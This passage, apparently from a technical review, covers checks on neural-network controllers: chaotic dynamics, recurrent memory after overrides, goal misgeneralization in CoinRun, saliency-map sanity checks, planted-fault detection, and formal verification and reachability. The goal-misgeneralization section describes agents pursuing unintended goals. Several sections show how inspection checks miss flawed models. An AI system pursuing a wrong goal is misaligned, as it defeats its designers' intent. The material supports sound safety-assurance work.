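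In one walking test, Young and Pugeault changed the starting angle of the walker's torso by 0.0005 degrees in each direction. The runs diverged after about 50 steps, and their total rewards differed significantly. Shifting the angle reading by the same amount in an open-loop check would probably have changed the action very little.

Better sensors only postpone the divergence. *On Distributional Reinforcement Learning in Chaotic Dynamical Systems* (2026) describes the Lyapunov time, 1/λ, as roughly how long predictions of the state stay meaningful. Dreamer V3's walking policies had an average λ of 0.161, which gives a Lyapunov time of about six steps. At that rate an error grows tenfold every 14 steps, so a sensor ten times as accurate would keep predictions accurate for only 14 more steps.

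A chaotic control loop can still be safe, though. Two runs of a walking robot can differ completely in the timing of their steps while the robot stays upright in both. A negative Lyapunov exponent doesn't guarantee safety, because the loop can converge on a harmful state. The exponent measures how quickly predictions fail, so an engineer still has to check whether any possible run is harmful.

Young and Pugeault (2026) found in *GIFT* that unstable dynamics often made humanoid robots fall over under SAC policies. They attribute this to the reward, which for walking covered only the torso's height, angle and speed and left the policy free to ignore everything else. To fix this, they continued training with a new reward for following the policy's own best run in every observed dimension. For the SAC humanoid's walk, this cut λ from 0.192 to 0.003 and slightly raised the original reward.

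Results with another algorithm, PPO, were mixed. The extra training didn't reduce λ for the walker's walk. On the humanoid's walk, the ordinary PPO policy had a λ of only 0.012 but scored 28 points out of 1,000. The SAC policy was far more chaotic but scored 920. The PPO robot may have been on the ground, where small disturbances have little effect.

### Hidden memory

A policy with memory, such as the LSTM policy in the compressor study, also responds to earlier inputs. Alves Neto lists such recurrent policies among the main remedies for delay.

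Suppose, for example, that a policy controlling the pressure in an air tank keeps a running total, h, of every pressure shortfall. When the current shortfall is e bar, the policy raises the pressure by 0.5e + 0.1h bar. In ordinary operation, errors die away and the running total helps correct for steady leaks.

During maintenance, an operator takes over and holds the pressure 0.4 bar low for 20 steps. The policy's commands have no effect during this time, but its memory adds the shortfall at every step and reaches 8. The operator then restores the target pressure and hands back control. A check that starts with an empty memory predicts no correction, because the pressure is on target. But with the total of 8 still in memory, the policy raises the pressure by 0.8 bar, then by another 0.32 bar, which takes the tank past its limit of 1 bar above target. Control engineers call this integrator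 windup and design against it, but they can't inspect a trained network's memory as easily as a running total.

*Interruption-Aware Recurrent Reinforcement Learning for UAS Navigation Under Temporary Overrides* (Conrad, Panda and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar problem in simulated drones. The policy steers a drone past moving traffic using readings that are sometimes old or missing, so it needs memory to keep track of other aircraft. When a safety system or remote pilot temporarily takes over, the policy's memory keeps updating in response to manoeuvres the policy didn't choose.

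After these overrides, Conrad and colleagues could recover less information about the task from the policy's memory, and the risk of collision rose. An override can therefore prevent one collision and make another more likely. Conrad and colleagues also tested three networks redesigned to take the interruption into account. The best had 74% fewer collisions after interruptions than the standard recurrent policy, and did no worse on uninterrupted flights. Overrides also leave the drone in a different place, which could add risk. But the redesigned networks were overridden too, so the handling of memory probably explains much of the difference in collisions.

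Engineers can disturb the memory directly, much as the walking-robot study replaced parts of it. *Unraveling the Hidden Dynamical Structure in Recurrent Neural Policies* (2026) added random noise to a policy's memory at one moment, without changing its observations or environment. The effects lasted longer in arcade games with moving enemies than in mazes. An ordinary sweep, gradient or SHAP calculation treats only the current readings as inputs, so it doesn't test the memory in this way.

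### Hazards that no input measures

Some hazards don't appear in the policy's inputs. ACAS Xu is a collision-avoidance system that advises unmanned aircraft when to turn, and researchers have built neural networks to replace its very large table of rules. *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe* (Bak and Tran, 2022) lists seven inputs: the distance to one intruder, its direction and heading, the speeds of both aircraft, the time until they reach the same altitude, and the previous advice. These inputs don't describe a second intruder or a mountain.

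A policy with no terrain input could avoid an intruder by turning into a mountain. An engineer can't sweep an input that doesn't exist or calculate a gradient for it. SHAP values would still add up to the full change in the output, so an engineer couldn't tell from the plot that an input was missing. The policy might rely entirely on sensible inputs and respond plausibly to each one, and so pass all three checks.

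A policy may also lack information that another part of the system has. Conrad and colleagues note that a drone's onboard detector may pick up hazards that are missing from the data sent to a policy on the ground. Engineers can look for such gaps by comparing the policy's inputs with their list of what can go wrong at the plant.

### Rare regions and shared samples

Even when the inputs include every hazard, the tested states may not include any where the policy fails. By the earlier sampling calculation, 800 random states will probably miss a fault that affects 1 state in 10,000. Running all three checks on the same sample doesn't improve those odds, because the gradients and SHAP values are calculated at the same 800 states.

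Bak and Tran show that sampling can completely miss a failure. They analysed ACAS Xu in the closed loop under favourable conditions, with perfect sensors, an aircraft that followed the network's advice instantly, and an intruder that flew straight. They worked backwards from collisions to find starting points that lead to them, rather than sampling starting points. It usually took them less than a minute to find a case where the aircraft came within 500 feet of each other. In one case, the drone was already moving clear of the intruder's path when the network turned it back.

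They then ran 100 batches of 1.5 million random simulations for each of two situations. When the aircraft started at different altitudes, the batches averaged 0.07 collisions each, so at least 93 of the 100 had none. In every collision in these 150 million runs, the drone was flying at 343 feet per second or less, whereas working backwards had found a collision at 964 feet per second.

*Verification of Neural Network Control Policy Under Persistent Adversarial Perturbation* (Wang, Weng and Daniel, 2019) reports that a deliberate attack on a controller balancing a pole on a cart exposed a weakness that extensive random simulation had missed.

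### The wrong goal

A policy can also respond sensibly at every step while pursuing a goal its designers did not intend. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, call this goal misgeneralization. The policy keeps its skills in a new situation but uses them towards the wrong goal. This can happen even when the reward is correct, unlike the case of the delivery vehicle that scores well by driving in reverse, where the reward is at fault.

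Langosco and colleagues' main example is CoinRun, a video game in which a character avoids enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. In training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level, next to a wall. When they moved the coin elsewhere, the character still dodged the obstacles skilfully but generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level. Reaching the coin and going right had earned the same reward throughout training, so the reward did not favour the intended goal.

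Similarly, if a factory's demand always rose at the same time each morning in training, a compressor policy might learn to follow the clock instead of the forecast. It would run well until the factory changed its shifts.

Attribution gave only an ambiguous warning in CoinRun. The gradient of the critic's reward estimate with respect to the picture highlighted the end wall at least as much as the coin. But the coin was always beside the wall in training, so someone who didn't already suspect a problem could easily accept a map that highlighted both.

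A perturbation test gave a much clearer answer. On 950 pictures from different stages of the game, the critic's estimate was about the same whether or not the coin was visible. But this didn't fully explain the policy. When the researchers made the end wall passable, the critic gave its highest estimates just before the wall, but the character ran straight through it all 114 times it got there. The critic had learned to value the wall while the policy had learned to go right, so an engineer who explained only the critic would have misidentified the policy's goal.

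In another game, the character collected keys to open chests and earned a reward only for opening chests. It trained with twice as many chests as keys. When it later faced twice as many keys as chests, it went out of its way to collect keys it couldn't use.

More varied training helps. Placing the coin randomly in 2% of CoinRun's training levels greatly reduced the problem, but someone has to know which variation matters. Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025) proved in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* that ordinary training can produce a policy that pursues the wrong goal if situations that distinguish it from the right one are rare enough. For example, if total reward runs from 0 to 1 and only 1 training level in 10,000 distinguishes the goals, pursuing the wrong one lowers the average reward by at most 0.0001. Training that stops within 0.001 of the best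 possible average could easily leave such a policy in place.

One proposal is to have an adversary choose the training levels where the policy falls furthest short of the best achievable reward. A policy that ignores the true goal does badly on levels where the true and wrong goals require different behavior, so the adversary will keep choosing those levels. In theory, a policy that nearly minimizes its worst shortfall can't lose much of the true reward by pursuing the wrong goal. In experiments, current versions of the method reduced the problem but didn't always remove it. The method needs a reward that remains correct in these unusual levels and a simulator that can produce them.

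Deciding whether a policy has failed in this way still requires a judgment about harm. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) notes that Langosco and colleagues formally define goal-directed behaviour but not how low the reward must be to count as failure. For a safety case, the engineer would replace "low reward" with specific harmful states.

### Running the perturbation tests in the closed loop

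Running perturbation tests in the closed loop answers the argument about two plants, because the delayed plant would visibly fail within a dozen steps. How well it addresses the other problems depends on what the test includes.

| Problem | Does closed-loop perturbation find it? |
|---|---|
| Delay or a more responsive plant | Yes, if the test uses the real plant or an accurate model |
| Small errors that grow | Yes, if the engineer compares runs from nearly identical starts |
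| Hidden memory | Yes, if the runs include overrides and long disturbances, and keep the memory intact |
| A hazard that no input measures | Only if the simulator contains the hazard and the engineer records it |
| A rare region | Only if the search reaches it |
| The wrong goal | Only if the test separates that goal from the intended one |

A test can also miss instability that doesn't appear in the signals the engineer records. Wafi notes that a loop's output can respond stably to commands and disturbances while an unstable part of the system stays hidden, because its effects cancel in the output. For example, a run that records only tank pressure could miss a growing imbalance between two compressors whose combined output stays constant.

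Closed-loop runs are slower and more expensive, so engineers would like open-loop results to predict them. *Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?* (Wang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) compared published scores for self-driving systems tested both ways. Across seven systems, the distance between the planned path and a human driver's path did not reliably predict performance in a simulator. The system with the smallest distance had the second-worst driving score.

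A newer open-loop score, which checks planned paths for collisions, leaving the road and lack of progress, did much better, with a rank correlation of 0.90 with the closed-loop score across eight systems. The collision part alone had a correlation of only 0.45. The system with the best open-loop collision result came fifth in the simulator, largely because of penalties for driving too slowly, so its lower rank there isn't evidence of danger. *DriveHierarchy* (2026) found correlations of 0.42 to 0.66 between open-loop tests and closed-loop driving for models that process both images and language.

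Open-loop results can therefore help engineers choose which systems to test further. But the three checks probably predict closed-loop performance less well than these driving scores do. The scores measure the quality of answers about a scene or of planned paths, while a gradient or a SHAP value doesn't measure whether an action is good.

*Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026) gives one reason for the gap. Open-loop tests put the driving system in situations that an expert driver reached, while closed-loop tests put it in situations that its own actions created. The review also notes that closed-loop results depend on the simulator's dynamics. In the example at the start of this section, a simulator with no actuator delay would show the error shrinking fivefold at every step, even if the policy was meant for the plant where the error grows.

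## How often do these checks miss a flawed model, and how much should passing them raise confidence?

A check that some unsafe controllers pass can still be useful, as long as safe ones pass it much more often. To find out how much a pass should raise confidence, researchers have to try the check on models whose flaws they know, usually because they planted them. They can count the flawed models that pass (misses) and the sound ones that fail (false alarms). Researchers have mostly done this with image classifiers and game-playing agents, so an engineer has to work out which results apply to a controller with a few physical inputs.

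### Testing claims about game-playing agents

When a network's input is an image, researchers usually present gradients, perturbation results or attributions as a saliency map, a heat map that highlights the pixels that matter most. *Exploratory Not Explanatory* (Atrey, Clary and Jensen, 2019) surveyed 90 reinforcement-learning papers and found 46 claims based on such maps in 11 of them. Only three of the claims came with further experimental evidence.

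They then tested three such claims on policies for two Atari games. They restated each claim so that an experiment could refute it, naming the highlighted objects, what the agent had supposedly learned about them and the behaviour that should follow. Next they changed the game itself, for example by moving an object, and recalculated the maps. Saliency methods usually blur or mask pixels instead, which can produce pictures the game would never show.

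In Breakout, the player bounces a ball off a paddle to knock out bricks. The map highlighted a tunnel through the bricks, which seemed to support a popular claim that agents learn to aim at tunnels. If they do, moving the whole pattern of bricks sideways should leave the tunnel about as bright on the map. Instead, the tunnel's highlight weakened when the bricks moved left and strengthened when they moved right.

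The other two claims concerned Amidar, in which the player covers a maze while avoiding enemies. The maps seemed to highlight enemies more strongly when the enemies were near the player. But over 1,000 frames, the correlation between an enemy's distance from the player and the strength of its highlight ranged from −0.30 to 0.12 across the five enemies. When the researchers moved the enemies themselves, every correlation was within 0.07 of zero.

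The maps also highlighted the displayed score, which suggested that the agent used it as a guide. Atrey and colleagues froze the display, reset it every few steps, replaced it with random numbers or made it count down. These changes reduced the agent's reward by different amounts, but the highlight stayed much the same. So the policy did depend on the display, and an engineer who investigated the highlight would have found a weakness, but the map gave almost no indication of which changes would do the most harm.

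Three claims about agents trained with one algorithm can't establish a miss rate, especially as nobody had planted the flaws. In the tunnel and enemy tests, the researchers measured changes in the maps, not whether the agent aimed at tunnels or avoided enemies. The results still give good reason not to infer behaviour from a map alone. Atrey and colleagues recommend using maps to suggest explanations, then testing those explanations with experiments.

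### Does the method depend on what the network learned?

If a method gives the same result for a trained network and a random one, it can't reveal a fault that training created. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, tested for this by replacing an image classifier's weights with random numbers, layer by layer from the output back to the input, and recalculating the saliency map at each stage. In a second test, they trained networks on pictures with shuffled labels. These networks memorized more than 95% of the training labels but did no better than chance on new pictures.

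The plain gradient changed substantially in both tests. Guided BackProp, a variant that discards negative values as it works back through the network, gave almost the same map no matter how many layers were randomized. Its maps resembled the output of an edge detector, a program that outlines shapes in a picture without using a trained network.

After several layers had been randomized, a person could still make out the bird in the integrated gradients map, and the ranking of pixels by absolute value remained similar. But the ranking by signed value lost its correlation with the original almost as soon as the top layers were randomized. Integrated gradients multiplies gradients by the difference between the input and a baseline, so the picture can remain visible in the map whatever the weights are.

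The same thing can happen with physical inputs. In the earlier example of two correct rankings, pressure was typically 0.1 from its background average and the demand forecast 0.5 from its own. Suppose a linear policy's two weights are drawn at random from the same normal distribution centred on zero. SHAP ranks the forecast first unless the pressure weight is more than five times the forecast weight in magnitude, which means it does so in 87% of these random policies. The gradient ranks the forecast first in only half of them.

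A SHAP ranking by absolute value may therefore mostly show which inputs vary most. An engineer can check this by randomizing the controller's weights 100 times and recalculating the ranking each time. If most of the random networks have the same top input as the trained one, the ranking is weak evidence that training taught the policy to use that input. Bezold and colleagues did a similar test with a single network when they compared a trained compressor agent with a barely trained one, and the ranking did change.

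Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, object that the results of these tests depend on the task. In a picture of one handwritten digit, the digit is the only thing to highlight, so a trained network and a random one could give similar maps even if the method works. To avoid this, they joined pairs of photographs, such as an espresso and a baboon, and let only one photograph in each pair determine the label. Guided BackProp passed this version of the test because it highlighted both photographs for a random network but only the relevant one for the trained network.

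They conclude that the randomization test may be too weak to distinguish between methods. Their examples also show why a failed test needs further checking. Passing shows only that a method's output depends on the model's weights on that task, and the method can still miss a fault.

### Randomization tests on policies

*Benchmarking Perturbation-Based Saliency Maps for Explaining Atari Agents* (Huber, Limmer and André, 2022) applied the test to five perturbation methods, using reinforcement learning agents for four Atari games and 1,000 states from each game. Most of the maps changed considerably when the researchers randomized the output layer, which turns the network's internal signals into values for each action. The maps from Noise Sensitivity, a popular method that blurs one small patch of the picture at a time, changed much less.

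The cause was the formula for a patch's importance:

S = ½ · ‖q − q′‖²

Here q is the list of estimated values for all available actions, and q′ is the same list after the blur. The formula adds up the changes in every action's value, so it measures general disturbance in the output, whichever action the agent chooses. When Huber and colleagues scored only the chosen action, the maps depended much more on the output layer. An engineer who pools several actuators into one importance score should check for the same problem.

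The researchers also tested whether the highlighted pixels mattered. They hid the whole picture, then revealed about 1.2% of it at a time, starting with the pixels the map ranked highest. If the ranking is right, the agent's output should recover quickly. They avoided the reverse test, which deletes the highest-ranked pixels first, because it is too similar to how perturbation methods make their maps.

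Even so, the results depended heavily on what the researchers used to hide the pixels. The table gives the area under the recovery curve for the estimated action value in Pac-Man; higher is better. Occlusion covers one small patch at a time.

| Map | Picture hidden with black | Picture hidden with random values |
|---|---|---|
| Occlusion, using black patches | 3.08 | 0.54 |
| Occlusion, using grey patches | 0.32 | 2.98 |
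| Random ranking of pixels | 0.53 | 0.85 |

Each version of Occlusion does far better than a random ranking on one test and worse than random on the other. An engineer who ran only one test could judge either version excellent or useless, depending on the test. For a controller, the equivalent choice is the background set. If the engineer validates a SHAP ranking by replacing inputs with background values, a different background set may change the result.

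Huber and colleagues expect their findings about importance formulas to also apply to agents with non-visual inputs, provided the agent chooses from a fixed list of actions. Continuous actions, such as compressor setpoints, would need further adjustments.

### Planting a fault in an image classifier

Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, tested whether explanation methods can detect a flawed model. They trained classifiers on hand X-rays, knee X-rays and photographs of dogs, and added an irrelevant cue (a hospital tag, a striped pattern or a blurred background) to the training pictures of one class. They called a model flawed if adding the cue to other pictures switched its answer to that class more than 85% of the time, and sound if this happened less than 10% of the time.

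They then made saliency maps for pictures that contained the tag and compared each map with an ideal one that highlighted only the tag. A score of 1 means the two are identical.

| Pictures | Method | Flawed model | Sound model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hand X-rays | Gradient | 0.65 | 0.56 |
| Hand X-rays | Integrated gradients | 0.67 | 0.46 |
| Knee X-rays | Gradient | 0.51 | 0.42 |
| Knee X-rays | Integrated gradients | 0.47 | 0.41 |
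| Dogs | Gradient | 0.71 | 0.76 |
| Dogs | Integrated gradients | 0.79 | 0.77 |

The maps highlighted the tag when the model relied on it, but they highlighted it nearly as strongly when the model ignored it. On the dog photographs, the gradient maps highlighted the tag slightly more clearly for the sound models than for the flawed ones. When the cue was a blurred background, all the methods struggled to show that flawed models relied on it, even though the researchers knew what to look for.

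Someone who doesn't know about the tag may inspect only pictures without it. For such pictures of hands, the gradient maps of flawed and sound models had a similarity of 0.37. Adebayo and colleagues conclude that the maps don't reveal an unknown cue. The figure is hard to interpret, because 0.37 is only weak similarity by their own rule of thumb, so the maps did differ. But an engineer with a single model has no sound copy for comparison, and may not be able to tell which differences indicate a fault.

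They also asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine-learning model, to rate dog-breed classifiers from 1 (definitely don't deploy) to 5 (definitely deploy). The table gives the median ratings. SmoothGrad is the noise-averaged gradient, and TCAV measures how much a model depends on a concept that the user names.

| Explanation shown | Told about possible cues? | Sound model | Flawed model |
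|---|---|---|---|
| None | No | 4 | 4 |
| SmoothGrad | No | 4 | 3 |
| SmoothGrad | Yes | 4 | 3 |
| TCAV | No | 4 | 3 |
| TCAV | Yes | 3 | 2 |

Explanations made people somewhat more cautious about flawed models, but the median participant rejected a flawed model only when they had both TCAV and a warning about cues. TCAV also requires the user to think of the right concept to test. For a factory controller, the user would have to suspect that the policy relies on the time of day before they could test for it.

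### Information that people can't see

In *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)*, Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues (2022) argue that these similarity scores are hard to interpret and can't be compared across types of explanation. They asked whether explanations contain any information about the flaw, even if people can't see it. For each of three cues, they trained 100 flawed and 100 sound classifiers on pictures of simple shapes. They then trained a second model to predict from a single explanation whether it came from a flawed classifier.

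When given heat maps from classifiers not used in its training, the second model was right 72% to 83% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Its accuracy was higher, at 84% to 90%, on pictures of the affected class that didn't contain the cue. So heat maps can contain traces of a flaw even when the cue isn't in the picture, but Cardozo and colleagues found that people often can't perceive these traces.

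This is encouraging for future tools, but the second model had a large advantage in this test. It learned from 140 labeled classifiers, half of which had the same flaw it had to detect. An engineer looking for an unknown fault has no such examples. Even with this training, the second model was wrong about 17% to 28% of the time.

### Policies with known weaknesses

Beylier, Selder and colleagues (2025), in *Attention Trajectories as a Diagnostic Axis for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, report a more favourable result for attribution. They added up the attribution for each object in a game and compared agents trained with four algorithms. In Breakout, the bricks received about 60% of the total attribution in agents trained with DQN or QR-DQN, and about 20% in agents trained with A2C or PPO.

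The researchers then changed the colour of the bricks. The DQN and QR-DQN agents failed almost completely, while the others played about as well as before. Changing the colour of the score display and the wall, which had both received little attribution, made no measurable difference to any agent's play. QR-DQN had scored about the same as A2C and PPO in the unaltered game, so no one could have detected its weakness from the score alone.

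They also built a version of Pong with a second ball that earned no reward. For agents trained on it, that ball still received some attribution, and in controlled trials the agents sometimes played it when they could have played the useful one. An engineer could have used the attribution to find this unintended habit.

In another experiment, a simulated arm had to press one of four buttons, guided by a camera and by proprioception (readings of its own joints and muscles). The buttons never moved in training, and proprioception received more attribution than vision, which suggested that the policies had memorized where the buttons were. When Beylier and colleagues trained other policies with buttons that shifted by 10 centimetres, the sight of the buttons received significantly more attribution.

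That supports the explanation, but the two groups also differed in skill. The policies trained with fixed buttons scored 76.4 on average, and those trained with moving buttons scored −4.5. Some of the difference in attribution could therefore reflect how well each group had learned the task. Testing the original policies with the buttons moved would show more directly whether they had memorized the positions.

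The Breakout result is good evidence that attribution can reveal a weakness that matters in the closed loop. It doesn't show how many other weaknesses attribution would miss, because the researchers tested only a few changes and did not start with a list of planted faults.

### From pictures to physical inputs

Some of the problems with images should be less severe for a controller with nine inputs. An engineer can sweep each input in minutes, and can read nine labelled bars more easily than a heat map of thousands of pixels. The bars also have no picture outlines that could mislead the engineer. Apart from estimation error, SHAP with independent sampling gives zero attribution to any input the policy ignores, which should prevent the kind of false alarm that the hospital tag caused.

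The blurred background was hard to detect because no single pixel contained it. A controller could also rely on a pattern across several readings or over time, such as the order in which two sensors respond, and no bar in the chart would stand out. The planted cues in the image experiments were also all irrelevant, whereas many dangerous controllers use the right inputs with too much gain.

Researchers could measure a miss rate directly for small controllers. They would train some policies with planted faults, such as a reversed response over a narrow range, and mix them with sound policies. Engineers would then run the checks without knowing which policies were faulty. Small networks train quickly, but a precise estimate would need many of them. If 15 out of 50 faulty policies passed, the measured miss rate would be 30%, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 19% to 44%. That rate would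 apply only to the kinds of fault the researchers planted.

### What three passes are worth

An example with invented figures shows how miss rates affect confidence. Suppose that, before any checks, a policy has a 20% chance of being unsafe. Each check passes 95% of safe policies and 30% of unsafe ones. Bayes' rule gives the chance that a policy is unsafe after it passes one check:

P(unsafe | pass) = p·m / [p·m + (1 − p)·s]

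Here p is the chance before the check, m is the share of unsafe policies that pass, and s is the share of safe policies that pass. The result is 0.06/(0.06 + 0.76), or 7.3%.

What happens after three passes depends on whether the checks miss the same policies. The table follows 1,000 policies, of which 200 are unsafe.

| How the checks err | Unsafe policies that pass all three | Safe policies that pass all three | Chance that a passing policy is unsafe |
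|---|---|---|---|
| Independently | 5 | 686 | 0.8% |
| Always together | 60 | 760 | 7.3% |
| Independently, but no check can detect the faults in half of the unsafe policies | 88 | 686 | 11.4% |
| Independently, but no check can detect any of the faults | 171 | 686 | 20% |

If each check misses a flawed model 20% of the time and the checks err independently, the chance that a flawed model passes all three is 0.8%. If the checks always give the same result, that chance stays at 20%, and the second and third passes add no evidence. A linear policy is close to this second case, because sweeps, gradients and attributions all recover the same coefficients.

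In the third row, policies with undetectable faults pass each check 95% of the time, as often as safe ones, so more checks of the same kind can hardly help. No number of passes can bring the chance that a policy is unsafe below 100/900, or 11.1%, because 100 of the unsafe policies are indistinguishable from the 800 safe ones. In the last row, the checks are open-loop and every fault comes from the plant, such as an actuator delay, so passing them doesn't change the chance that a policy is unsafe.

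Part of the increase in the third row comes from weaker checks, because each one now misses 62.5% of all unsafe policies. But undetectable faults also raise the risk when each check's overall miss rate stays at 30%. If they affect only a fifth of the unsafe policies, and each check misses 13.75% of the rest, the chance that a policy is unsafe after passing all three checks is 4.8%, about six times the figure for fully independent errors. Measuring each check's miss rate separately would not reveal this difference. Researchers would have to run all three checks on the same unsafe policies and count how many pass every one.

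The results also depend on the share of policies assumed to be unsafe before the checks. If that share were half, the figures in the first three rows would be 3.1%, 24% and 34%. Each figure is the chance that the policy is unsafe, not the chance that it will cause an accident on a given day.

Passing a check can even lower confidence in a policy if unsafe policies pass more often than safe ones. This might have happened in Malili's robot-arm experiments if an engineer had passed only the policies with small gradients.

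### Arguments with several legs

Safety engineers faced this problem long before learned controllers. They sometimes support one claim with two or more separate lines of argument, called legs, such as a mathematical proof and a series of tests. Bloomfield and Littlewood (2003), in *Multi-Legged Arguments*, examined how the diversity of the legs affects confidence in the claim. Littlewood and Wright, in *The Use of Multi-legged Arguments to Increase Confidence in Safety Claims*, analysed an idealized example to calculate how much confidence a verification leg adds to one based on statistical testing. They used a Bayesian belief network, which represents uncertain facts and the probabilities that connect them.

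Littlewood and Wright compare the informal reasoning behind such arguments with the case for multi-version software, in which separate teams write the same program in the hope that when one version fails, another will work. But Littlewood (2000) states in *The use of proof in diversity arguments* that claims of independence between the versions' failures "are not believable", and that the dependence between those failures largely determines how much reliability engineers can claim.

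A short calculation shows one way that dependence arises, even between checks that share no data or software. Some faults are harder to detect than others. Let θ be the chance that a particular unsafe policy passes a check, and let m be the average of θ over all unsafe policies. If two checks have the same θ for each policy and err independently on it, the share of unsafe policies that pass both is

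P(both miss) = m² + Var(θ)

where Var(θ) is the variance of θ. The share equals m² only if every fault is equally hard to find. In the example where a fifth of the unsafe policies have undetectable faults, m is 0.3, so independence would predict that 9% pass both checks. The true figure is 19.6%.

The three checks on a controller usually have more in common than hard-to-detect faults. Engineers may run them on the same sampled states and the same version of the policy, and leave the plant out of all three. Bloomfield, Littlewood and Wright argue in *Confidence* that confidence in a claim depends on uncertainty about what underpins the case for it. If the sampled states don't represent operation, all three results are weaker evidence.

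A different kind of test can therefore add more than another check of the same kind. In the third row of the table, three passes leave an 11.4% chance that the policy is unsafe. A fourth open-loop check with the same limitations would reduce this only to 11.2%. If the engineer instead ran the policy with the plant, in a closed-loop test that passes 95% of safe policies and 30% of unsafe ones, whichever fault they have, a pass would reduce the chance to 3.9%. These figures are invented too, and to justify the 30%, the engineer would need results from running the closed-loop test on policies already known to be unsafe.

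## What further evidence does a safety case need?

A closed-loop test covers only the runs that engineers try, but the claim in a safety case usually covers every permitted starting state and disturbance. To support that claim, engineers can prove properties of the network and the closed loop, block unsafe actions during operation, and search systematically for hazards they have overlooked.

| Gap | Evidence that addresses it | What can undermine that evidence |
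|---|---|---|
| Inputs that nobody sampled | A proof about every input in a region | A network too large to analyse, or a bug in the software |
| The effect of actions on the plant | Reachable sets, invariant sets and certificates | A wrong model of the plant |
| Unsafe actions during operation | A shield that blocks them | A wrong model, or a wrong sensor reading |
| Hazards that nobody listed | Hazard analysis | Gaps in the analysts' knowledge |

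### Proving a bound for every input

Verification software can bound a network's output over a whole region of inputs without sampling it. Kwiatkowska and Zhang explain this with a small ReLU network, whose first output is

z₁ = ReLU(x₁ + x₂), z₂ = ReLU(x₁ − x₂), y = ReLU(z₁ + 3z₂)

Both inputs range from −1 to 1. Suppose y is a command to an actuator, and an engineer wants to prove that it never exceeds some limit.

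The simplest method, interval arithmetic, computes the range of each quantity in turn. Both x₁ + x₂ and x₁ − x₂ lie between −2 and 2, so z₁ and z₂ lie between 0 and 2, and y is at most 2 + 3·2 = 8. This bound is correct but too high, because z₁ reaches 2 only when x₂ is 1, and z₂ only when x₂ is −1.

Linear bound propagation keeps track of how each neuron depends on the inputs. When h lies between −2 and 2, ReLU(h) is never above the straight line 1 + h/2. Replacing both neurons with their lines gives

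z₁ + 3z₂ ≤ 4 + 2x₁ − x₂ ≤ 7

To get a tighter bound, the software can split the problem into two cases. If x₁ + x₂ is negative or zero, z₁ is exactly 0, and the line for z₂ gives a bound of 6. Otherwise z₁ is exactly x₁ + x₂, and the bound is again 6. The network outputs 6 at x₁ = 1 and x₂ = −1, so the bound can't be any smaller.

| Claim | Intervals | Lines | Lines with one split |
|---|---|---|---|
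| y never exceeds 7.5 | Unknown | Proved | Proved |
| y never exceeds 6.5 | Unknown | Unknown | Proved |
| y never exceeds 5.5 | Unknown | Unknown | Refuted by x₁ = 1, x₂ = −1 |

A verification method is sound if every property it reports as proved really holds. It is complete if it never answers "unknown" and reports a violation only when there is one. Bounding a network's outputs with intervals or lines is sound but incomplete. For a ReLU network, splitting the problem into enough cases makes the method complete, because the network is linear once each neuron is fixed as on or off. However, each neuron that could be either on or off can double the number of cases, so 30 such neurons can produce about a billion cases.

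A sample of gradients can miss the steep switch, but a sound bound over any range of inputs that contains the switch must include both 0 and 1.

An annual competition aims to compare the scalability and speed of neural network verification tools objectively (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026, *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*). *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) lists 25 sets of problems, with networks of up to 138 million parameters. The largest network classifies photographs, and some of its problems change only a single pixel. The ACAS Xu collision-avoidance networks, which are closer to a typical controller, have about 13,000 parameters and five inputs.

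The tools can be wrong. After allowing for small rounding errors, the organisers recorded 437 incorrect results or missing counterexamples for SobolBox, which relies on sampling and doesn't claim to be sound. Four of the other six tools had between 2 and 20 each. Some counterexamples broke a property on one type of hardware but not on another because of rounding. An engineer should therefore confirm an important proof with a second tool and account for rounding on the computer that will run the controller. Kaulen and colleagues want tools to eventually produce checkable proofs.

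A proved limit of 6 on a command is an open-loop result, so the engineer also needs to know what a command of 6 does to the plant.

### Following every trajectory

Reachability analysis checks whether the plant could enter a harmful state from a given set of starting states. The software computes a set that contains every state the plant could be in after one step, then uses that set to compute the next. If none of these sets overlaps the harmful states, no trajectory from the starting set can cause harm during the time analysed, provided the plant model is right.

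Keeping the sets small is difficult. For example, the earlier plant without a delay follows x(t+1) = x(t) + u(t), with the policy u = −1.2x. Suppose x starts between 0.9 and 1.1. The table compares the true range of x with the range that interval arithmetic gives if it treats x and u as unrelated.

| Step | True range | Range from intervals |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.9 to 1.1 | 0.9 to 1.1 |
| 1 | −0.22 to −0.18 | −0.42 to 0.02 |
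| 2 | 0.036 to 0.044 | −0.44 to 0.52 |
| 3 | −0.009 to −0.007 | −1.07 to 1.06 |
| 4 | about 0.002 | −2.34 to 2.34 |
| 5 | about 0 | −5.15 to 5.15 |

The computed range grows because it includes combinations that never happen, such as a high x with the command for a low x. If harm begins at a distance of 3, this method can't prove that the plant is safe, even though the true error has shrunk almost to zero. Better tools track the link between state and command, but some of the excess usually remains and builds up over many steps.

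*ARCH-COMP26 Category Report* (Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues, 2026) describes the state of the art. Four tools attempted 12 closed-loop problems, each covering at most 40 seconds of operation. No controller had more than 1,000 neurons, five hidden layers or 12 inputs. The tools proved and refuted essentially the same cases as in 2025, although one had become much faster.

Results varied widely between tools. For a drone that had to reach a set height and stay there, CORA finished the proof in 33 seconds. CROWN-Reach divided the starting states into 1,024 pieces and took almost an hour. JuliaReach succeeded only when the starting range was a hundredth as wide in each of six dimensions, or a trillionth of the original volume. No tool solved the full version of a spacecraft-docking problem, although simulated runs looked stable.

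Training a controller on sets of possible states instead of single states can make it faster to verify. In a navigation task, CORA took 2.3 seconds to verify a controller trained this way, compared with 412 seconds for one with standard training.

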